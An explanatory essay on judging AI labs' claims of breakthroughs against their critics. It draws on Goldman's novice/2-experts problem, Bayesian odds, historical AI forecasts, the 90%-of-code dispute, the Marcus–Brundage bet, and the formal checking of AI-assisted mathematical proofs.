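# How Outside Observers Should Weigh AI Labs' Claims of Imminent Breakthroughs Against Independent Critics

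## Who makes the claims, what kinds there are, and why they are hard to judge

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) regularly announce results, publish test scores and predict what their systems will do within a few years. Academics, journalists and rival researchers regularly reply that the companies exaggerate. Much of the argument concerns systems that only the company can use, or events that have not happened yet. Outside observers have neither inside access nor the expertise to settle the matter alone, but they must still decide how much to believe, because laws, investments and careers depend on their judgment. The difficulty is older than the companies. AI researchers were already making ten-year predictions, and drawing scorn for them, in 1957.

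### The parties

Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. They know the most about their own systems because they keep the training records, run the internal tests and see the failures that never become public. They also sell those systems and raise money on expectations about the next ones.

Third-party evaluators test the labs' models. They include the UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, and METR, a private non-profit in California that measures how well models carry out long tasks. How closely they can examine a model usually depends on what the lab agrees to show them.

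Critics are people outside the labs who publicly dispute what the labs claim. An academic critic may rework the published evidence or attack the reasoning built on it, while a journalist may find employees and documents that contradict an announcement. Some critics have their own stake in the dispute, because they work for competitors or staked their reputations years ago on the view that the technology would fail. Finally, forecasters put probabilities on future events, often in tournaments that score them afterwards. These roles often overlap. For example, a lab's chief executive who predicts what AI will do by 2030 is acting as a forecaster, since even an insider cannot yet observe what will happen by then.

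### Four kinds of claim

The evidence that could confirm a claim depends on the kind of claim. A result claim is a claim that a system has done a particular thing. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and published the model's proofs. Any competent mathematician can check the proofs for errors. But the proofs alone cannot show how the model produced them, for example whether staff chose the best of many attempts, so outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for that part of the announcement.

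A measurement claim is a claim that a system reached a certain score on a test. For example, in November 2025 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) of 500 real problems in open-source software. Another group can confirm such a score by running the same model on the same tasks under the same conditions, but rerunning the test won't show how far the score carries over to ordinary programming work.

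Process claims concern what happens inside a company. In December 2025 Anthropic published a survey in which its staff estimated that they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it raised their productivity by about half. Outsiders cannot repeat the survey. Confirming the estimates would require an audit of the company's records, or an experiment, observed by outsiders, in which staff did comparable tasks with and without the model. The estimates are some evidence, but people can misjudge their own speed.

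A forecast is a claim about what AI will do by some future date. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected systems with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Observers can't confirm a forecast like this until the date passes, and even then they can do so only if they agree on what counts as matching a Nobel Prize winner.

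Speakers often mix the four together. A lab that has a proof may offer it as grounds for a prediction about the whole of science, which makes the prediction seem as solid as the proof. But an observer can accept the proof entirely and still doubt the prediction.

### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called the observer's position the novice/2-experts problem. A person hears two apparent experts contradict each other and must decide which to trust more, without first becoming an expert. Goldman traces the question to Plato, who has Socrates ask whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

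Scientists face a milder version of this problem when they judge their colleagues, because they can start from their own knowledge of the subject. A novice either has no opinions in the field or has too little confidence in them to judge others by them. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime and hears two witnesses disagree. The juror can at least find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. The question is whether similar checks exist for people who claim to know something rather than to have seen it.

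The content of experts' arguments is one obstacle to judging them. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot establish whether it is true. The novice may not know the vocabulary, or may understand the sentence but have no way to assess it. For most people, "the model reasons instead of recalling its training data" is esoteric. An exoteric statement, such as "the company has published the test questions", lies outside the field, and the novice may be able to check it. Much of an expert's case consists of esoteric statements. Even a novice who accepted them all would struggle to judge how strongly they support the conclusion, and experts often disagree about that too.

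Goldman lists five sources of evidence that remain open to the novice:

1. The arguments that the experts put forward. A novice who cannot verify the premises can still watch the exchange. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other leaves objections standing, that is some sign of who knows more. Goldman warns that a practised debater can look well informed through polish alone.
2. Agreement from other experts, which adds nothing where the others merely repeat one leader's opinion.
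3. Appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, including the degrees and professional posts that such people award.
4. Interests and biases. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies sponsored.
5. Track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source.

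Goldman argues that novices can judge an expert's past answers even when they cannot judge the present ones. A statement is esoteric only from a given position, so a prediction that novices cannot assess now may be one they can check later. In 2000, an ordinary resident of Santa Fe could not say whether the city would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and check. If experts repeatedly get such predictions right, a novice can tell that they know something without learning how they know it.

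One fair objection is that a novice who grades the experts' debate is already posing as an expert. This objection is strongest against the first source, where the novice must recognise a good answer, and weakest against track records of plainly observable events. Goldman's own verdict is mixed. He notes that jurors can seldom look up a witness's record, and that a whole research community may share a bias, such as a habit of overstating its evidence to outsiders to win funds. The worry about shared bias applies to both sides of the AI debate, since companies and their academic opponents both compete for money and attention.

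### Belief as a matter of degree

None of the five sources delivers a verdict. Each makes a claim more or less probable, so it helps to begin with a number, however rough. A person's credence in a claim is the probability that the person gives to it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a credence in the light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

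The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Goldman uses this ratio to work out how much an extra expert's agreement is worth.

Suppose a lab says that its unreleased model can do a certain task, and an observer thinks the claim has a 20% chance of being true. The lab then invites an outside group to test the model. Suppose also that labs issue such invitations for 60% of their true claims and 20% of their false ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Out of 100 such claims, 20 would be true and 80 false, and labs would invite testers for 12 of the true claims and 16 of the false ones. The invitation therefore raises the probability that the claim is true from 20% to 12/28, or about 43%.

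If the lab had issued no invitation, the ratio would have been 40% over 80%, or one half, which would have lowered the odds to 1 to 8 and the credence to 11%. Silence can therefore be evidence against a claim if a lab with a true claim would probably have spoken. A confident press release should barely change the credence if the lab would have issued it whether or not the claim was true, because its ratio is then close to 1.

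The percentages in this example are invented, and real ones are rarely available. The rule is still useful because, to apply it, the observer has to ask how often the same evidence would turn up if the claim were false, a question people tend to skip when a demonstration impresses them. The observer can multiply in further evidence in the same way, as long as each new item doesn't just repeat one already counted.

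### Early errors on both sides, 1957 to 1967

Outsiders can now check claims from the 1950s and 1960s that they could not judge at the time, and these claims show both enthusiasts and sceptics going wrong. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk, written with Allen Newell, to a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. Both men were founders of AI and later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The published version, Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, contains four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Critics would accept computer-written music as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

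Simon also made more careful claims in the speech about the present. According to the long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), he described a program that found proofs of theorems and another that played decent checkers, and he warned that successful examples were still very few. The forecast went far beyond these results. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the speech. The other three predictions are harder to judge because they depend heavily on what counts as "important", "considerable" and "most".

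Critics objected before the ten years were up, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein record heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians. One of the mathematicians, Richard Bellman, replied in a *Letter to the Editor* with a "Principle of Optimism" for anyone who wanted honour as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." Simon's later defence of his predictions suggests that forecasters are not the best judges of their own forecasts. In an exchange of emails four decades later, Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

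The perceptron shows how a claim can grow between the laboratory and the newspaper. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed it with US Navy funding. It was an early neural network, a machine that learns by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. In July 1958 the Navy showed the press a simulation of it on an ordinary computer. The simulated perceptron correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of a field in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

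A notice in the Navy's Digital Computer Newsletter (1958) described a system that recognised its surroundings "without any human training or control" and called the concept "successfully demonstrated and proven", although the pilot machine was still about a year from completion. Rosenblatt (1958) gave a more exact account in the laboratory's own magazine. The simulations that had confirmed the theory used a perceptron that an experimenter had to train. Left alone, that version drifted towards giving the same response to every input. Rosenblatt had a mathematical proof and an unfinished simulation for a modified version that would sort images unaided.

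Rosenblatt made bold claims, and the article opens by announcing a machine that responds "like the human mind". But it also tells readers to expect no practical applications "in the immediate future", which the newspaper's readers would probably not have guessed. His long-range ideas have held up better than the publicity around them. He hoped for machines that could distinguish human faces and translate speech, and neural networks now do both, though it took decades.

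Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND research institute in California, criticized the whole pattern of promises. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that there were four types of intelligent activity and that significant progress in two of them would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort. Chess belonged to one of those two. He wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess" and recalled that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a program by Newell, Simon and a colleague in 1960.

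The evidence was already becoming outdated. In January 1967, according to CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) entered MacHack, a chess program by MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt, in a Boston chess club tournament. The program beat Dreyfus the same year. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) tells the story with relish; Papert was an opponent of Dreyfus and had arranged the match. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game beside Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that the remark was a statement of fact about existing programs, not a prediction. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have made it had he known that a strong program was about to appear.

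Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, checked the record and found that Dreyfus never declared that no computer would beat a ten-year-old at chess. That myth grew out of the report of the 1960 game. Dreyfus accepted that computers could play chess in principle, and he was right to doubt Simon's timetable, since there was still no computer champion by the end of 1967. But he did list chess among the "uncomputable games", and Martin and Williams reconstruct why. A computer could not search every line of play, because there are at least 10<sup>120</sup> possible games. Chess had no known mathematical shortcut of the kind that solves the matchstick game nim. Dreyfus also thought that rules of thumb for discarding bad moves would never capture what an expert sees on the board. When Deep Blue won in 1997, it combined fast, selective search with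 a store of 700,000 past grandmaster games, which those arguments had not covered. Dreyfus had ruled out the methods people knew of in 1965, but a claim that computers cannot do something has to rule out unknown methods as well.

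## Restating a claim so that it can turn out false

Simon never said who would decide whether a theorem was "important", and Dreyfus put no date on his remark about amateur chess. No amount of evidence settles claims like these, so an observer should rewrite them before looking at any. A usable version fills in six blanks:

1. The system: which model, whether the public can use it, and how much help people may give it.
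2. The task: what exactly the system has to do.
3. The measure: what someone will count, such as lines of code, hours saved or errors.
4. The threshold: the number that separates success from failure.
5. The date by which it must happen.
6. The judge: who decides, and from what records.

The observer asks what result each side expects. If a lab and its critic expect the same result, they are arguing about words or about how much the result matters, and a test won't settle the dispute. If they expect different results, the threshold for judging the claim belongs somewhere between the two. When a speaker leaves details of a claim unspecified, people tend to fill them in once they know the outcome, choosing the reading that suits them.

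### Ninety percent of the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a question about jobs. He said that a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was three to six months away, and that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the design decisions and judge whether the result was secure.

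The statement has a threshold and a deadline of 10 September 2025 at the latest, but it doesn't specify whose code counts as "the code", how to measure the share, or who would judge the result. Reporters immediately supplied their own interpretations. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported it as 90% of all the code produced, and a photo caption in the article changed the twelve-month "may" to "will".

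Amodei's claim has at least four possible readings. He could have meant all the code in the world, or only Anthropic's. He could have meant lines of code, and then it matters whether throwaway scripts count or only lines that engineers merge into a shared codebase. Or he could have meant nine-tenths of the work of programming, although his remarks about what programmers would still do make that less likely.

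On the widest reading, the forecast failed badly. In September 2025 The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reached the same conclusion from company disclosures that AI wrote over 25% of code at Google in late 2024 and perhaps 20% to 30% at Microsoft in April 2025.

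Amodei defended the forecast on the narrower reading. That autumn he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it did on many teams, but "not uniformly".

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, checked this defence in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. In October 2025 he estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that the company merged, and around 90% only on a minority of teams. If every script that was at all useful counted, the company's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. The figure for the same company in the same month therefore depended on whether throwaway scripts were included.

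Greenblatt also estimated how large the miss was. He read Amodei as giving roughly a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six months. He guessed that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did. A miss of that size should lower an observer's trust in Amodei modestly. Greenblatt was more troubled that Amodei would not plainly admit the miss.

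The technology writer John Gruber reached the opposite verdict. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he returned to the forecast after a year, expecting to laugh at it, and concluded that AI may well have been generating 90% or more of new lines of code by then. He offered no measurement. Much of his disagreement with ITPro arises because he judged the forecast at twelve months instead of six and counted programs that nobody would have written without AI.

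Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the share at Anthropic had risen to more than 80% of merged code in May 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* cites the company's filing to sell shares, which gives more than 90% of contributions in September. If the share passed 90% between those dates, it did so 14 to 18 months after Amodei spoke, which is 8 to 12 months late. Greenblatt had expected 9 to 15 months. The measure is still loose because the filing never defines a "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out.

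Elsewhere the figures are much lower. Developers at more than 500 organisations estimated in early 2026 that AI wrote about 30% of the code they merged, according to DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady*. In August 2026, Amplifying (2026) looked at 600 recent proposals for changes to public software and found visible signs of an AI agent in 21%. The true share is probably higher, since code that a programmer pastes in from a chatbot leaves no such sign. Readers can also easily mistake one person's share for a company's. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that the head of Anthropic's coding product had written no code for more than two months, when the company as a whole had not reached 90% AI-written code.

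If the claim is about the share of work rather than lines of code, even Anthropic is far from 90%. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The evaluator METR (2026) suggests that lines can grow faster than work because AI may write longer code for the same function, and may speed people up most on code that wasn't important enough to write before. Anthropic itself calls an eightfold rise in lines per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reports that Amodei later said a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs just as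 many engineers. This is consistent with his March 2025 forecast, but makes it much less dramatic than it sounded.

Amodei's opponents were no more exact. The day after his talk, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said AI would write more like 20% to 30% of code. That was much closer than Amodei's figure for the industry as a whole in September 2025, though it is now badly wrong for Anthropic's own code. Krishna also gave no date, and his figure roughly described what was already happening. Using data that stop around the end of 2024, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions by US programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub.

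### Critics' claims with the same blanks

According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of the labs, told an audience at the Royal Society in October 2025 that large language models were "deeply flawed imitators". An observer can't check this claim, because a model that passes a test of comprehension may still only be imitating a reader who understands, however hard the test is. To make the claim testable, a critic has to name a question that a system without real understanding would get wrong.

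A different problem with "hitting a wall" is that it can mean several things, some true and some false. At the end of 2025 Marcus wrote that many would agree the field had reached "a point of diminishing returns for scaling", meaning that bigger models trained on more data were improving less. This could be true while progress continued by other methods. If the phrase means that models have stopped improving at long tasks, the evidence is against it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a magazine's account of them, progress remained exponential on tasks where a computer can check the answer. But if the phrase means that models have poor judgement, critics can cite the same work. METR asked models to design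 new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful.

Other predictions fit any outcome. Marcus also wrote that Wall Street had begun to lose confidence in generative AI, and that "Valuations may go up before they fall". Because he gave no date, neither a rise nor a fall in share prices could show the prediction to be wrong.

A crash forecast can be made specific enough to turn out false. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) chose criteria based on published revenue figures, such as whether Nvidia's data-centre revenue would fall below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. Remmelt, who bet on a crash, put his chance of winning at about 25%, and Marcus put it at about 4%, so both expected no crash. A crash would favour Remmelt's view by about six to one (25/4), while no crash would favour Marcus's by only about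 1.3 to one (96/75).

### What counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, causes the most trouble because the standard for it shifts. In 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said he was "70 to 80% there". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said AGI had already arrived, but his standard was an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia at zero. Marcus, according to R&D World, thinks the whole framing is wrong. All three could give these answers even if they agreed on exactly what current models do.

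Without a fixed definition of AGI, a lab that promised it by a certain year can adopt a lower standard as the year approaches, and a critic who said it was impossible can add a requirement each time a model meets the last one. A fixed definition makes the forecast easier to judge. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of old forecasts, includes one by the programmer Victor Taelin, who expected his company to have AGI by the end of 2025 and defined it as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. The definition is eccentric, but the reviewer could mark the forecast false without further argument. Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human was rated only "mostly false", because models are so uneven that the comparison is hard to make. When someone says AGI is near, the observer should replace the word with the speaker's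 definition, and can't assess the forecast if the speaker has none.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage tried to fix in advance the terms of a bet on AI progress. Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, expected fast progress. If AI systems can perform at least eight of the ten tasks they listed by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus picks.

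On purely financial terms, Brundage should accept those stakes only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Marcus needs only a 9% chance, so his acceptance is weak evidence of what he believes, and both men warn readers not to infer his views from the odds. They have also promised to donate the money whoever wins, so the main thing at stake is reputation. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

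A panel of judges whom both men accept will decide. The judges can also count a task that nobody has attempted, if they think a system could do it for about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's effort. The bet is still open, with almost thirteen months to run. These are the tasks, with the 2026 results that bear on them:

1. Follow a new film without reading reviews, know when to laugh, and explain the twist and the characters' motives. Open. A fair trial needs a film too recent for the model's training data.
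2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text. Open, and a trial needs an equally recent book. Metaculus forecasters gave 99% to something similar, but with a deadline of 2030.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, up to the standard of the New York Times, without obvious inventions. Doubtful. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who is no sceptic about AI, still called the writing of AI agents poor that August.
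4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Partly met. Cotra reports that Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, but that is an old game. In the card game Slay the Spire, agents with software built for that game won 6 of 10 runs at the easiest setting and none of 21 two levels up.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases. Open. The bet does not say how many briefs in a row a system must get right, and the result may depend on that number.
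6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. Partly met. In May Zvi, in *AI #169*, noted a complete rewrite of the programming tool Bun in nine days, at over a million lines. But a rewrite has the old program to copy from, and length doesn't show that code is free of bugs.
7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help. Not met, if Cotra is right about the prose.
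8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, again almost unaided. Not met on present evidence. Cotra did not think that AI had yet produced even a festival-quality short film from a one-paragraph prompt, though this also requires the pictures.
9. Make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, almost unaided. This is Brundage's strongest case. An OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, in May, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, mentions. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and how much people helped.
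10. Translate published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Close. An amendment requires success on 20 papers out of 20. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with results that proof-checking software accepted, but those were their own proofs and not other people's papers.

Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. The book and the screenplay both depend on literary quality, so one persistent weakness could make AI fail both, and Brundage would then need it to succeed at all the other eight. A person can therefore expect very fast progress and still bet on Marcus.

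The bet is much better than an argument about AGI, but "engaging" and "Nobel-caliber" are as open to interpretation as Simon's "important". Marcus and Brundage dealt with this by appointing judges, though no one can tell in advance how they will rule. Even Marcus, who devised the tasks, gave a wide range at the end of 2025, when he wrote that no system had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)" of them.

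### Rewriting two vague claims

Brockman expects AGI within a couple of years and describes it as AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Critics say that AI has hit a wall. The table fills in the six blanks for each claim. The numbers are suggestions that the two sides could negotiate.

| | "AI will do almost any task on a computer" | "AI has hit a wall" |
|---|---|---|
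| System | Any model OpenAI sells, working without human help | The best model open to the public |
| Task | 200 one-day jobs, ten from each of 20 office occupations | Designing new tests of AI models, as METR has asked models to do |
| Measure | Jobs that a manager accepts uncorrected, without knowing who did them | Share of designs that experts call useful |
| Threshold | At least 8 of 10 jobs, in at least 18 occupations | At least one in four |
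| Date | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | A third-party evaluator that both sides accept | METR's researchers, without knowing which model produced a design |

For the office jobs, someone who shares Brockman's view might say 75% and a critic 10%. The second question is about judgement because the critics' case looks strongest there. Suppose a lab researcher gives an 80% chance that models will reach the threshold and a critic gives 15%. If the models reach it, the result favours the researcher's view by about five to one (80/15). If they don't, it favours the critic's by about four to one (85/20). If the question had asked for a single useful design from any model, both might have said 95%, and an observer would have learned nothing from the result about which of them to trust.

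Even a carefully worded forecast can turn out to be ambiguous. In January 2026 Cotra gave about a 20% chance that, within the year, AI would write from scratch a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August AI agents could do the mathematics, but several people told her they doubted the agents could explain it well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she called the forecast ambiguous but beaten in spirit. She would have avoided that objection if she had asked whether AI would find a publishable result, regardless of who wrote it up.

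## Looking for something outsiders can check

Once a claim specifies a system, a task and a threshold, the observer can ask what the speaker has published that outsiders could test. Often they can test only some parts of an announcement. For example, outsiders could check OpenAI's Olympiad proofs, but not how the model had produced them.

### Five grades of evidence

The evidence a lab can offer for a result runs roughly from weakest to strongest as follows:

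1. Bare assertion. In September 2026 OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems, but not which ones, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Until the proofs came out, mathematicians had nothing to examine.
2. Selected outputs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents "a selection of ten results". Readers can study those ten, but they can't tell how many other attempts failed.
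3. Full outputs. The lab fixes the tasks in advance and publishes everything the system produced, failures included. Someone still has to judge whether each output is right.
4. Outside review. Specialists whom the lab does not employ examine the work and say under their own names whether it holds up. The observer has to trust their competence, and has to trust the lab to have shown them what mattered.
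5. An artifact that anyone can test. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim in algebra, which he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified it. They needed only to do the algebra.

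This order ranks evidence that a result is true, and it changes for other questions. For instance, a full record of successes and failures is better evidence of how reliable a model is than a single perfect proof.

### Why a passed check outweighs the speaker

When a lab only asserts a result, the strength of the evidence depends on how readily the lab would assert a false one, so its honesty and finances matter a great deal. If a proof passes a sound check, the strength of the evidence depends instead on how often the checker would accept a false proof.

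Suppose, for illustration, that an observer gives a claim 50% credence if it comes from a trusted lab and 5% if it comes from a distrusted one. An encouraging sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises these to 75% and 14%, so whether the observer believes the claim still depends on trust in the lab. Now suppose that true claims always come with a proof that passes a check, and that only one false claim in 10,000 does. The credences rise to 99.99% and 99.8%, so the observer can believe the result without trusting the lab.

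Motives still affect everything the check does not cover, including which results a lab publishes and how it describes them. Someone dishonest might also prove an easier statement that resembles the famous one, so a good check has to allow for cheating.

### October 2025: ten problems with existing solutions

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind hundreds of unsolved questions. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists them and records which are still unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that the company's model GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

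*Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival lab Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted the post.

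A proof checker would not have caught this mistake. The solutions in those papers were probably correct, so formal versions of them would probably have passed. The suggestion that GPT-5 had worked them out was false. The Decoder points out that "found solutions" can mean either solving problems or looking up the answers. An observer with no mathematical training could still have asked who said the problems were unsolved and how hard that person had looked for existing solutions.

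The critics were right about the post, but the episode was poor evidence about what such models would be able to do next. Bloom himself said that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was already impressive. About seven months later, there was a clear counterexample to the view that language models could not do original mathematics.

### May 2026: the unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can lie exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. In 1946 Erdős showed that a grid with carefully chosen spacing gives about n<sup>1 + c/log log n</sup> pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

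On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements contain at least n<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon showed that δ can be 0.014.

The construction generalises the one Erdős used. He treated the points of the grid as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. He chose a distance whose square can be written as the sum of two squares in many ways, so that many pairs of points lie that far apart. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of richer number systems, each forming a regular lattice in a higher-dimensional space. Very many steps between points in these lattices have length one in every coordinate, and they keep that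 length when one flattens the lattice onto the plane. Known theorems guarantee that suitable number systems exist.

OpenAI published the proof along with a paper by nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a shorter version of the proof that they verified themselves, followed by individual comments. Daniel Litt writes that OpenAI staff asked him to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory, and that he was soon convinced. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, calls the result a milestone but says he lacks the background to assess the proof in detail, so the paper represents fewer than nine independent checks.

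Even so, the evidence was very strong. Bloom had already contradicted OpenAI in public, so his agreement counted for more than a friendly expert's. The whole argument was also in print, so any specialist who distrusted OpenAI's choice of reviewers could check it for errors.

Outsiders knew less about how the model had found it. OpenAI said the model had worked autonomously, but according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, outside experts had seen only an edited version of its reasoning, not its original output. OpenAI also said it had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" without saying how many. It did publish how often the model solved this problem with different amounts of computing, which at least shows whether the solution was a fluke.

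### November 2026: the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on the line where the real part is one half. These inputs determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from its predicted value. The Riemann hypothesis, as the conjecture is known, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Michael Atiyah, who was far more eminent than most who attempt it, had announced a proof in 2018 that failed.

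On 20 November 2026, in the week of Anthropic's stock market debut, Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Forecasters had considered such a result unlikely. He released a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check step by step, but no conventional paper. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that day that experts still had to confirm that the code stated the right problem and that the proof had no hidden assumptions.

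Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* how to check a Lean proof from someone who may be trying to cheat. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that this is the statement mathematicians care about. Someone could cheat by altering a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial. The checking program therefore compares the theorem, and every definition it relies on, with a trusted copy.

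The Riemann hypothesis already had a trusted formal statement. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, some twenty months before Alpöge's announcement. The theorem he proved matches Mathlib's definition exactly, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Neither he nor Claude could therefore have adjusted the wording to suit the proof.

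The program then checks the proof's axioms, the assumptions it takes for granted, and permits only Lean's three standard ones. Roughly, these allow a mathematician to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, to treat equivalent objects as the same, and to pick an element from any nonempty collection. The restriction matters because an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step and Lean will fill the gap with an extra axiom, which the program detects.

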